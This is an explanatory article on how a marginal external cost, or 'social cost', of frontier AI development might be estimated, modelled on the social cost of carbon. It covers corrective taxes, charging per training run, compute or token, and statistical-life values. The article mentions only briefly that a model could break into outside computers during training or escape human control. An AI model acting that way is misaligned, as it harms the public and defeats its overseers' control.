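# Estimating the marginal external cost of frontier AI development

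## What would a "social cost of AI" measure?

A "social cost of AI" would be a money value for the harm that one more unit of frontier AI development imposes on people who neither carry it out nor pay for it. A frontier model is one whose general capability is at or near the highest that any developer has reached. The unit could be one training run, one unit of computing, or one public release of a model. The term is modelled on the social cost of carbon, which is the present value of the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Economists have published estimates of the social cost of carbon since at least the early 1990s, and US regulators have used them since 2008. No one appears to have published an estimate of the full social cost of AI, but there are estimates of parts of it and of related quantities, such as how much a society should spend on AI safety.

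### External cost and the corrective tax

In 1920 the British economist Arthur Pigou described costs that an activity imposes on third parties and that market prices leave out, such as the damage from factory smoke. Economists now call these external costs, or negative externalities.

Suppose a brickworks fires 100 batches a week, and its smoke costs the neighbours $2,000 a week in laundry and doctors' bills. The average external cost is $20 a batch. One more batch may cost them more than that, say $30, because extra soot does more harm when the air is already bad. The marginal external cost is the extra harm from one more unit, here $30, and it is the relevant figure for deciding whether to fire another batch. An owner who pays nothing for smoke will fire the extra batch whether it earns $45 or $10, even though a $10 batch earns less than it costs the neighbours. With a tax of $30 a batch,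 the owner would still fire the $45 batch but drop the $10 one. Economists call this a corrective, or Pigouvian, tax.

The rule for the rate carries over directly. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of possible AI taxes, write that a corrective rate should approximate the marginal external cost of the harmful activity. Set it too low and some of the harm stays unpriced; set it too high and the tax stops activity worth having. They also record the usual objection: the marginal cost is often hard to estimate, and a government cannot make the tax depend on everything that affects the expected harm. (A tax per batch charges a brickworks with a tall chimney and clean fuel as much as it charges a filthy one.)

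### How the social cost of carbon is computed

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives a full calculation in its *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023). It defines the social cost of a gas as the monetary value of all future net damages from adding one ton of that gas to the atmosphere in a given year. The damages are net because some effects of warming are beneficial, and the calculation subtracts them.

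Modellers first project population, income and greenhouse gas emissions to 2300. The EPA used probabilistic projections from Resources for the Future, a research institute, which cover a large set of possible futures, each with its own likelihood. A simplified climate model called FaIR then converts emissions into concentrations in the air, and concentrations into global temperature. Other models add sea-level rise.

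Next, equations called damage functions estimate the monetary damage from a given temperature and sea level. The EPA used three: one for subnational regions, one for countries, and one based on a statistical summary of earlier studies.

The last step is discounting, which scales future losses down to present value. At a constant 2% a year, $100 of damage a century from now counts as about $14 today, compared with about $23 at 1.5% and about $8 at 2.5%. The EPA's rates start at these three levels and decline over time because long-run interest rates are uncertain.

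So far the calculation gives the cost of climate change as a whole. To isolate one tonne, modellers run the chain twice. The first run follows the projected path. The second is identical except for a small pulse of extra emissions in a single year, which leaves the world very slightly warmer in the years that follow and so slightly poorer. The social cost of carbon is the difference between the two worlds:

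social cost of carbon = (1 / N) × sum over all years t of [damage in t with the pulse − damage in t without it] × (present value of $1 in year t)

where N is the number of tonnes in the pulse. The EPA repeated the exercise many times with different random draws of the uncertain inputs. Three damage functions and three discount rates gave nine distributions of results, each with a long right tail, meaning a small number of draws with very large damage. The agency then averaged across the damage functions.

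### The values and their spread

For a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020, the EPA estimated a cost of $120 with a starting discount rate of 2.5%, $190 with 2% and $340 with 1.5%, all in 2020 dollars. Lowering the rate by one percentage point therefore nearly triples the estimate. The estimate is also higher for later emissions. At the 2% rate, it is $230 for a tonne emitted in 2030 and $310 for one emitted in 2050.

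Earlier official values were much lower. The central US figure for 2020 emissions had been $51, as the Union of Concerned Scientists noted in *UCS Delivers Letter Signed by Hundreds of Scientists Supporting EPA's Proposed Update* (2023). *EPA releases updated elevated estimates for the social cost of greenhouse gases* (2024) puts the $190 at more than 2,000% above the first Trump administration's value, which implies that value was under $10. According to the EPA, that administration kept the existing models and nearly every other assumption but changed two methodological choices: it tried to count only damage inside the United States, and it discounted at 3% and 7%.

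Academic estimates also vary, partly because each covers a different list of damages. Adding fisheries, corals, mangroves and seaports to one widely used model raised its value from $51 to $97 a ton, according to Eos' *With the Ocean Included, the Social Cost of Carbon Doubles*. *Heat stress adds $41 per ton to the estimated cost of carbon* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study of worker productivity lost to heat. These increments come from different models, so they can't simply be added to the EPA's $190. But they support the EPA's warning that leaving out a damage amounts to valuing it at zero, and that its figure is therefore probably too low.

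The largest recent values depend on how much the rest of the world emits, because that affects how much damage an extra tonne does. Down To Earth's *Climate damage cost up to 4 times higher*, a summary of the annual review *10 New Insights in Climate Science 2026/2027*, reports one model in which a tonne emitted in 2025 costs about $194 if countries adopt an efficient, coordinated climate policy and about $437 if they carry on as usual.

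### How the US government treats the figure now

The social cost of carbon entered US regulation after a court ruling in 2008. A federal appeals court sent a fuel economy rule back to the Department of Transportation because the department had given no value to cutting carbon emissions. The court accepted that estimates varied but held that the value was "certainly not zero".

The second Trump administration has since abandoned the figure. Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, a White House memorandum of 5 May 2025, states that the federal government no longer maintains a uniform estimate and that the occasions on which an agency will need a money value will be "few to none". Where case law obliges an agency to count emissions, the memorandum tells it to do so without putting a dollar value on them, because the uncertainties are too great. The uncertainties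 it lists include future economic growth, future population, new technology, the choice of discount rate, and whether humans are changing the climate at all. The next month, the EPA followed the policy and put no money value on climate damage in its analysis for the proposed repeal of power-plant emission limits, according to Chemnick (2025), *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*. The agency has now made that repeal final, according to Law360's *EPA Repeals Power Plant Greenhouse Gas Rule*.

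Some critics of the social cost of carbon want strong climate policy. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Social Cost of Carbon Is Gone*, written by an economist who helped produce the Biden-era estimates, argues that the models can yield almost any number depending on which reasonable assumptions are used. Partly for this reason, the United Kingdom dropped damage-based values in 2009. The European Union regulates emissions without putting a price on the damage. The same economist still rejects the administration's inference, because a harm that nobody can quantify may be large. A social cost of AI would face the same dispute and would rest on weaker data.

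### The same calculation for AI

The AI counterpart also compares a world with one more unit and a world without it. Per unit:

marginal external cost = (change in the probability of harm × money value of the harm) + change in expected everyday damage − the part the developer bears − external benefits

The "harm" in the first term is a catastrophe, meaning an event that kills a large part or all of humanity. To cover several kinds of catastrophe, an analyst would calculate the product for each and add the results.

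| Term | What it needs | Nearest counterpart for carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the probability of harm | The chance of catastrophe with this run and without it | Extra warming from the pulse |
| Money value of the harm | A value for lives lost, a decision about future generations, a discount rate | Damage function and discounting |
| Change in expected everyday damage | Records of losses such as fraud and hacking, and the share that AI caused | Damages on which data already exist, such as lost harvests |
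| Part the developer bears | What its owners and staff would lose, plus any compensation it would really pay | Close to zero for a single emitter |
| External benefits | Gains to people who neither build the model nor pay for it | Beneficial effects of warming, already netted out |

The fourth line is easy to overestimate for extinction risk. Developers have their own reasons to avoid extinction, but a firm with 5,000 staff employs fewer than one in a million of the people it would kill, so the firm's private stake is a very small part of the loss. The developer's share of everyday damage could be substantial if courts make it pay.

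In an invented example, a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion and one run raises its probability by one in a billion, so the first term is $100,000. Adding $3 million of expected everyday damage, then subtracting $500,000 that the developer bears and $2 million of external benefits, gives a marginal external cost of $600,000. Everyday damage and benefits mostly determine that result, and slightly larger benefits would make it negative, which would be a reason for a subsidy. If the run instead raises the probability by one in a million, the first term becomes $100 million and the total becomes $100.5 million, so the other terms barely affect it. An analyst could not determine from past events which of the two probabilities is right.

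A social cost of AI in this sense counts harm from misuse, accidents and loss of control, but excludes electricity use, emissions and lost jobs. Faivre and Cen discuss all three excluded items as grounds for AI taxes. They also point out that a tax on AI's environmental damage can double-count damage that other environmental taxes already cover.

### Where carbon and AI differ

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so a single price can cover a power station in Indiana and a car in Lagos. Other gases need their own values. The EPA puts methane at $1,600 a tonne and nitrous oxide at $54,000 (for 2020 emissions, at the 2% rate), because each gas affects society over a different timescale. AI development has no comparable standard unit. Two training runs may use the same amount of computing, but one may produce a model that stays inside the company behind heavy safeguards,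 while the other produces a model that anyone can download and modify. Both would incur the same charge under a price per unit of computing. The external cost also depends on how cautious each developer is and what its rivals would have built anyway. The social cost of carbon depends on what others do too, as the gap between $194 and $437 shows, but that dependence is on total emissions, which can at least be measured.

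Carbon damage also leaves a physical record in thermometer and tide-gauge readings, and researchers can now trace part of the damage to named companies. Down To Earth reports that the emissions of large fossil fuel and cement producers between 1854 and 2020 account for 24 to 37% of sea-level rise to date. A column on AI regulation in The National contrasts AI with Pigou's factory, where people could see the smoke, identify its source, measure it and eventually estimate the cost of the damage. According to the column, developers can test a model but cannot always explain why a capability appeared or predict how the model will behave.

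The third difference, and the hardest to get around, is that no AI catastrophe has happened, so there are no data on the losses one would cause. Climate economists can at least fit a damage function to past warming and losses, though critics object that they then extrapolate it far beyond the data. Smaller AI harms do leave records, so there is better evidence for estimating the everyday term than the catastrophic one.

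Faivre and Cen, writing on tax policy, reach a similar judgment. They list catastrophic risk among AI's potential externalities because private firms capture the gains from frontier development while the risk falls on society and future generations. They call its probability and expected harm "inherently speculative". They add that even if no catastrophe occurs, the possibility of one imposes costs through fear and the precautions people take.

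Their case for taxing AI does not depend on solving this problem. They give three purposes for a tax: correcting harmful activity, redistributing AI's costs and gains, and paying for public oversight. A government can pursue the last two without knowing the marginal external cost. Even for a corrective tax, they suggest that a government unsure of the right rate could aim below it, which would limit the distortion and still raise money. They see taxation as a complement to other regulation and doubt that it suits every harm. The economist Charles Jones (2025) calculates how much a society should spend to reduce existential risk from AI. He likewise ends by asking whether governments should tax chips, without computing a rate.

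## Should the cost be counted per training run, per unit of compute or per deployment?

A frontier developer can harm outsiders at more than one point, because training creates a new capability and release lets other people use it. Each of the three units leaves out some harms. A useful unit must be measurable by outsiders and rise with harm, and no unit meets both conditions for every kind of harm. Counting per training run suits theft and loss of control, while counting per deployment suits misuse. Compute is the easiest to measure, but a fixed cost per unit of compute soon goes out of date.

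### Training runs

A training run is the computation that sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Once the weights exist, a thief could copy them. A capable model could also do damage while its developer is still training or testing it, for example by breaking into outside computers. Both dangers exist even if the developer never sells access, so counting the cost per use would leave them out.

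Frontier training runs are few and expensive, but they are hard to count because it is hard to say where one run ends. Developers first train a model on a very large body of data (pre-training), then train it further for reasoning or particular tasks (post-training). *AI software progress*, a page by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, notes that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. Counting only pre-training will miss this kind of work, but counting every round of post-training may result in many runs for a single product.

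A model's capability can also come partly from an earlier training run. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Ho, 2026) gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Some of the danger from a distilled model comes from the earlier run, and an analyst has to avoid counting it twice.

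Harm also varies greatly between runs. A flat cost per run would be the same for a speech transcriber and a frontier model, so anyone giving an estimate has to specify the kind of run.

### Compute

Developers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The largest training runs have now probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The European Union's AI Act already uses this measure, setting a threshold for "systemic risk" at 10^25 training FLOP. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) points out that cloud companies also record how much computing each customer uses and whether it goes to training or to running a finished model.

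In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) conclude from a simple model of training costs that the runs with the most compute at any given date are the most likely to reach dangerous capabilities first. That conclusion does not establish how steeply risk rises with compute, and even a correct figure for this year would be wrong next year.

Pilz and his co-authors describe the reason with two functions. Hardware price performance, f_h, converts dollars invested (i) into operations. Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, converts operations into the model's performance (p):

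p = f_a( f_h(i) )

Both improve over time, which has two effects. A given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more people can reach it (the access effect). For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. A given budget also buys more performance, so the biggest spenders stay ahead (the performance effect).

Suppose a run of 10^26 FLOP has an expected external cost of $100 million, or $1 for every 10^18 FLOP. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the same capability needs a third of the compute after one year and a ninth after two. At the old rate, the run two years later would appear to cost outsiders about $11 million, although the model can do the same things. To keep the total at $100 million, the cost per FLOP must rise ninefold.

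A charge on dollars spent on compute would have to rise even faster. According to Pilz and colleagues, the price performance of AI chips doubles about every two years, so the factor becomes 9 × 2 = 18.

The ninefold rise tracks a fixed capability, which may not do the same harm two years later. If thousands of people already have an equivalent model, one more adds less danger. Defenders may also have used stronger models to fix the weaknesses that the older model could exploit.

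### How fast the cost per FLOP drifts

A threefold rate is at the low end of recent estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a forum post, compares three estimates of between roughly three and four times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses capability scores, training compute and release dates to reach a central estimate of six. Ho's best guess, which includes post-training, is ten. The highest figure here comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach each capability level and weights the levels subjectively.

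| Source | Compute for the same capability falls each year by a factor of | Cost per FLOP must rise over two years by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 | 4 to 36 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 36 |
| Ho | 10 (80% interval 2 to 50) | 100 (4 to 2,500) |
| MIRI | 60 | 3,600 |

In principle, an analyst could correct for changes in efficiency as economists correct prices for inflation. But on Ho's interval, the correction for just two years could be anywhere from a factor of 4 to a factor of 2,500.

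The evidence behind these rates is poor. Ho explains that researchers need each model's training compute, capability and release date, but developers often don't publish the training compute. Some trend lines are based on only a handful of models, and a few give absurd rates, such as 30,000 times a year. One of Ho's papers assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time. He now calls that assumption clearly false, and reports a critic's argument that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

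The rate may also depend on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gain between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large runs more than small ones. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer, on which current language models are built. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If that pattern holds, a single yearly correction would be too large for small runs and too small for large ones. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates from them to 10^23, a thousandth of the compute used in the largest runs today.

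Efficiency gains also eventually make compute harder to measure. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that as compute requirements fall, developers will be able to train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors. If one consumer graphics chip were enough, regulating by compute would probably become infeasible.

Small models already do much of what only large ones could do before. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) analysed benchmark results for more than 5,000 openly available language models and found that the model size needed for an average score of 35%, measured by the memory the weights take up, had fallen about tenfold in a year. A small model can still need a lot of compute to train. Puri also estimated the computing needed for disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns, using past cases to set their scale. Ten older data-centre chips, costing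 a few thousand dollars in total second-hand, would be enough for even his upper estimates.

Puri also measured the compute used for ordinary work such as protein structure prediction and call transcription, and each job needed more than any of the harmful campaigns. A uniform charge per FLOP would therefore charge a biologist more than a fraudster. He acknowledges that developers may tune models to score well on benchmarks, and that nobody has fully shown that models this small could carry out the campaigns successfully.

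### Deployments and tokens

Misuse and everyday accidents mostly happen after deployment, when people can use the model, so it makes sense to count their cost by how much the model is used. AI companies already measure use for billing in tokens, which are words or pieces of words that a model reads or writes.

Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens at the point of sale. They rate it as easy to audit as a tax on FLOP and much less risky for innovation. Since a company could under-report its tokens, the cloud provider would check the count. If that failed, the provider would apply a standard rate based on average usage, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the system from the inside. The same sentence can produce different numbers of tokens depending on the language and on how a model splits up text, so they want separate rates for different model families.

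Their tax is meant to offset lost jobs and tax revenue, and it would be a poor measure of danger because it is a percentage of the price, which falls quickly. GPT-4 cost $120 per million output tokens in early 2023, and the comparable GPT-4.1 cost about one-fifteenth as much, according to Puri. A 10% tax would have dropped from $12 to about 80 cents per million tokens, while the models' ability to help a criminal stayed much the same.

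A fixed cost per FLOP of use would also become outdated, because each FLOP does more work over time. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that efficiency improves about threefold a year, based on the fall in the price of running open models after removing the part due to cheaper hardware. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as the year before.

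Harm rises with use in cases like mass fraud, where more messages reach more victims. Across different uses, the amount of use predicts harm much less reliably, because a few thousand tokens of help with a weapon could do more damage than billions of tokens of help with homework. Unlike a universal cost per token, an estimate for a specific deployment can account for who has access and which safeguards apply.

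### Open weights

An open-weight release, in which the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and modify, needs its own estimate. The release is easy to observe, but later use is hard to observe because people run the model on their own machines. Irwin and colleagues list self-hosted models as an unsolved problem for a token tax.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back. Suppose one model in ten causes $50 million of harm a year for ten years, and the rest cause none. If the developer keeps the weights and withdraws the bad models after a year, the expected harm per model is $5 million. If it publishes the weights, the expected harm is $50 million, before discounting. For published weights, an analyst therefore has to count the expected harm from all future use at the moment of release, including use of modified versions that do not exist yet.

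### Charging before or after the harm

Once the unit is settled, a government could charge developers for expected harm or wait and charge them for the harm that occurs. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) compares the two in a mathematical model of deployment. One developer has already designed an algorithm and can release it in two periods, the short run and the long run. Harm to outsiders is uncertain and rises in proportion to the number of users.

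Immediate release to everyone is good for society if

v ≥ (N + χ) × s

where v is the value to each user after subtracting any expected harm to that user, N is the number of households, and s is the harm that society expects each household to suffer from one more user. The term χ (chi) is 1 if the developer suffers the same harm as a household and 0 if it suffers none. An unregulated developer releases the algorithm whenever v ≥ χ × d, where d is the developer's own estimate of that harm.

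Suppose there are a million households, each user gains $100, and each extra user is expected to cost every household a twentieth of a cent. The external cost per user is $500, so society loses about $400 on each one. The developer still releases the model, because it can charge each user $100 and bears at most a twentieth of a cent of the cost itself.

A developer can reduce uncertainty about an algorithm's harms by testing it on a small group before either releasing it widely or withdrawing it. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example. When expected harm is high, an unregulated developer still wants to test on more people than is best for society, because it ignores most of the harm and is more optimistic about the results.

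A charge imposed after harm occurs equals the damage that outsiders suffered. It produces the best outcome for society if the developer and society have the same beliefs about risk and the developer can pay in full. A developer more optimistic than society will release too readily. For example, if it expects to owe $50 per user when society expects $500, it will release at a price of $100 per user.

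Limited liability weakens the charge even when everyone agrees about the risk. Suppose the expected $500 comes from a 1% chance of $50,000 in damage per user, and the developer can't pay more than the $100 of revenue it earned. It then expects to pay $1 instead of $500. The problem is worst for a catastrophe, which could destroy far more than any company owns and might leave no survivors to compensate.

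A charge imposed before any harm occurs equals the damage the regulator expects. It can also produce the best outcome, but the exact rate depends on the developer's beliefs, which the regulator cannot observe. If the regulator asks developers what they believe, they have a reason to feign pessimism, because pessimists would pay less.

The paper concludes that corrective taxes fail under these conditions, but charges set in advance fail only in a fairly narrow way. A simple charge per user still leads to the right final release decision, because the regulator sets it at zero for an algorithm that is good for society on balance and takes all the revenue from one that is not. But the charge leads to an initial test of the wrong size, because a single rate has to apply to optimistic and cautious developers alike. Limited liability causes a similar error by making tests too large.

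Guerreiro and colleagues recommend limiting the number of test users, then deciding whether to approve or withdraw the algorithm. In their model, this achieves the best outcome even if the regulator doesn't know the developer's beliefs. For irreversible releases, such as open weights, the regulator allows only those that satisfy v ≥ (N + χ) × s. This special case leaves out the possibility that a developer could, in practice, test the AI model before releasing its weights. In both cases, the regulator still needs to estimate the external cost, at least to judge whether it exceeds the benefit.

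The result is also stronger than in the version that Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles first issued in 2023 and revised in 2024. In that version, the developer also chose how far to go beyond the state of the art, and uncertainty about harm grew with that distance. Testing and approval could not guarantee the best outcome, because a developer might build something too risky. A regulator could threaten to ban every algorithm that went too far, but would be tempted to approve one that already existed and looked beneficial. The 2026 version takes the algorithm as given, so it leaves out the decision that a cost per training run would influence.

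Both versions also assume that an algorithm with no users does no harm. That is reasonable for fraud or political polarisation, but a stolen model or one that escapes human control could do great damage before it has any customers. Testing has a related limit, because a trial with 10,000 users could reveal a common fault but would probably provide little evidence about a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe.

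## What is a catastrophe worth if only people alive today count?

To price the risk of a catastrophe, an analyst needs a money value for the catastrophe. The simplest method is to count only the deaths of people now alive and multiply them by the value per life that governments use in decisions about road safety or air pollution. At $10 million a life, roughly what US agencies use, the death of every American would cost $3.4 quadrillion ($3,400 trillion). The death of everyone in the world would cost $82 quadrillion at the US value per life, or about $14 quadrillion if the analyst scales that value to average world income.

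### The value of a statistical life

The $10 million is a value of a statistical life (VSL), which is what people pay to reduce a small risk of death, divided by the size of the reduction. In an example from EPA's explanatory page *Mortality Risk Valuation*, 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to cut their risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. The group could then expect one fewer death and would together pay $10 million for it. The agency stresses that this is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

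Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes two ways economists estimate these amounts. They can ask people what they would pay, or they can observe choices such as buying smoke alarms or taking dangerous jobs for higher wages. If a job pays $1,000 more a year than a similar safe job and carries an extra 1-in-10,000 annual chance of death, the implied VSL is $10 million. US agencies rely mainly on wage studies, while European agencies tend to use surveys.

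### What US agencies use in 2026

The highest current figure is from the Department of Transportation (DOT). Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in the version effective from March 2026, sets the VSL at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. DOT raises the figure as prices and real incomes rise. The EPA recommends $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, updated to the year of the analysis. In recent use that has been roughly $11.7 million, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw-Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life* (2026). The Department of Health and Human Services also still publishes VSL estimates, in its *Standard RIA Values 2026* (2026). A round $10 million is therefore a little low. With DOT's value, the US total would be $4.8 quadrillion.

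Two agencies changed their practice in early 2026, though neither adopted a new central value. In a January rule on gas turbines, the EPA said it would stop monetising the health benefits of cutting emissions while it considered other techniques. It argued that the dollar figures had suggested more certainty than it had, according to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026). The Daily Beast reports that the change covers fine particles and ozone, and quotes the agency's reply that not monetising a health effect doesn't mean ignoring it. The EPA's general advice on the VSL is still on its website.

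In 2024, the Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that set the value for people under 18 at $26 million, twice the adult value. It withdrew the guidance in a notice in the Federal Register (2026) because the evidence came from a handful of surveys, some of them of narrow groups such as parents in Milan and Orlando. The guidance also made the value of a person's safety drop by half on their 18th birthday. The commission has gone back to using one value for all ages, as other agencies do. Extinction would kill children too, and about a fifth of Americans are under 18, so doubling their value would raise the US total by about a fifth.

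### The sum for the United States and for the world

There are about 340 million Americans. At $10 million each, their deaths would cost $3.4 quadrillion, so a 1% chance that all of them die costs $34 trillion, or $100,000 a person. That is more than a year's GDP per person, which is about $85,000, as Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, points out. (The 1% is his benchmark for the risk from AI over the next decade or two.)

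| Whose deaths count | Value per life | Cost if all die | Cost of a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million Americans | $10 million | $3.4 quadrillion | $34 trillion |
| 8.2 billion people, at the US value | $10 million | $82 quadrillion | $820 trillion |
| 8.2 billion people, scaled to average income | $1.7 million | $14 quadrillion | $140 trillion |

The two world totals differ by a factor of about six because US income per head is about six times the world average of roughly $14,000 at market exchange rates. Adjusting incomes for local prices would narrow the gap.

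The VSL is scaled by income because it is meant to reflect what people would give up for safety, and poorer people have less to give up. If a poor country used the US figure to plan its own spending, it would spend far more on safety than its citizens would choose, and less on everything else. That reasoning is weaker when a developer in a rich country creates the risk and would pay the charge. Scaling by income also values a death in Lagos at a sixth or less of a death in Indiana, whereas the EPA applies one value within the United States regardless of income. A US agency that counted only Americans would leave out about 96% of the deaths.

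### How much safety spending Jones's model supports

Jones, an economist at Stanford, made the best-known use of these figures for AI. He has since taken leave to work at Anthropic, a frontier developer with a commercial interest in how governments treat AI risk.

In Jones's model, a typical person has income y and divides it between consumption, c, and spending on AI safety, x. At the end of a period of about ten years, humanity goes extinct with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. The person chooses x to maximise

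u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

where u(c) is the satisfaction (economists say utility) from consuming c, V is the value of the rest of life after the period, and β scales V down because it comes later. The best choice satisfies what economists call the first-order condition:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the satisfaction a person loses by giving up one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the expected gain from making survival slightly more likely. Conference slides by the economist Danial Lashkari, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, restate the condition as 1/VSL = −δ′(x). At a VSL of $10 million, people should keep spending until another dollar from each of them cuts the risk by only one in ten million.

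Jones rearranges the same condition to show what the share of income spent on safety, s, depends on:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × (value of remaining life ÷ one year's consumption)

The first factor, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The second is the size of the risk. The third is $10 million divided by annual consumption of $56,000, or about 180 for an average American. Jones thinks η is probably at least 0.01. With η at 0.01 and a 1% risk, the product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so a society should spend about 1.8% of GDP on safety.

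In the full model's baseline, optimal spending is much higher, at 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. The baseline assumes a 1% risk, at most half of which can be removed at any level of spending. It also assumes that spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. Halving either the risk or the value of life reduces optimal spending to 8.3% of GDP a year.

The optimum can also be zero, because even the first dollar may buy too little safety. Jones's approximate test is that a society should spend nothing if

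ξ × T × W < 1

where ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years in the period, and W is the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, it would be 0.3, and the model would recommend no spending at all.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the length of the period. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of runs and zero in 33.1%. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose. He drew the risk evenly from 0 to 2%, so only one draw in twenty was below 0.1%. Someone who found a risk of 0.01% as plausible as one of 1% would find that optimal spending was zero in many more runs. When Jones let the risk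 go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP and the share of runs with zero optimal spending fell to 12.8%. He gave no weight to future generations in any of these runs. Including them would raise optimal spending further.

Jones's comparison with Covid-19 makes the large shares less strange. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. Jones does not claim that 4% was the right amount, and in an earlier paper, he and two colleagues found that people would have given up 28% of GDP to avoid a slightly deadlier pandemic.

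The baseline figure of 15.8% comes from a preliminary draft from January 2025. Jones later published the work as a chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, and its abstract keeps the $10 million and $100,000 figures and the suggestion that spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified. The wording is slightly more cautious, however. In the draft, Jones called it "optimal" to invest at least 1% of GDP in most scenarios, but in the chapter's abstract, Jones wrote that such spending "can be justified". Gilson (2026), in a Stanford article about the research, still reports a mean of slightly more than 8%, with zero in about a third of scenarios.

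### Why this is not the marginal external cost

Jones takes AI development as given and asks how much to spend on making it safer. That optimal spending is a different quantity from the marginal external cost of AI, which is the expected harm one more run adds when safety precautions are held fixed.

Optimal safety spending and the external cost of a training run can move in opposite directions. If no safety research works, the optimal spending is zero, but one more training run that raises the chance of extinction by one in a million still costs Americans $3.4 billion in expected deaths. The run is, if anything, more worrying because nobody can make it safer. Conversely, a cheap and reliable safety technique could justify a large programme even if the next run adds almost no risk.

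Both calculations need a money value for the catastrophe, so that part of Jones's work applies here too. The effectiveness of safety spending does not apply, and his total risk of 1% can't be used as the risk added by one run. Lashkari asks what the externalities are and whether private decisions are inefficient. He also doubts that the amount of AI development and the amount of safety spending can be chosen separately, because most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect development.

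### The ordinary cost-benefit case for more spending

Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion with less theory. They argue that a government can justify spending much more to prevent catastrophes even if it gives no weight to future generations. They also argue that a policy that treated the loss of all future people as overwhelmingly bad would require extreme sacrifices from people alive now, and that voters would reject it. Cost-benefit analysis avoids this problem because it starts from what citizens are willing to pay.

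They consider a ten-year US programme against engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. It would cost less than $400 billion, and they expect it to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. By a global catastrophe they mean an event that kills at least 5 billion of a world population of under 9 billion, so each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in one. The benefit to Americans is:

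1. Lives saved in expectation: 0.1% × 5/9 × 330 million ≈ 181,500.
2. Value at $7 million a life, the bottom of DOT's range at the time: about $1.27 trillion.
3. Present value if the whole benefit comes after ten years, discounted at 7% a year: about $646 billion.

The programme passes a cost-benefit test even though Shulman and Thornley chose a low VSL and a high discount rate. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, and their $517 billion share of the benefit is enough to cover the cost. With the assumptions Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable (a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk, $11.8 million a life and a 3% discount rate), the benefit is about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

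Health economists sometimes value a year of healthy life at $50,000, a rule of thumb that Shulman and Thornley consider outdated and arbitrary. At $100,000 a year, they estimate the programme's benefit at $412 billion, barely more than its cost. At $50,000 the benefit would be half that, less than the cost of the whole programme, although they believe the benefits of many of its parts would still exceed their costs.

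The weakest step is the estimate that the programme would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley support it by asking the reader to imagine many worlds that all fit the present evidence, and claiming that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This restates the estimate without testing it. On their most cautious assumptions, the programme breaks even at a cut of about 0.06 percentage points, which leaves little room for error in the estimate.

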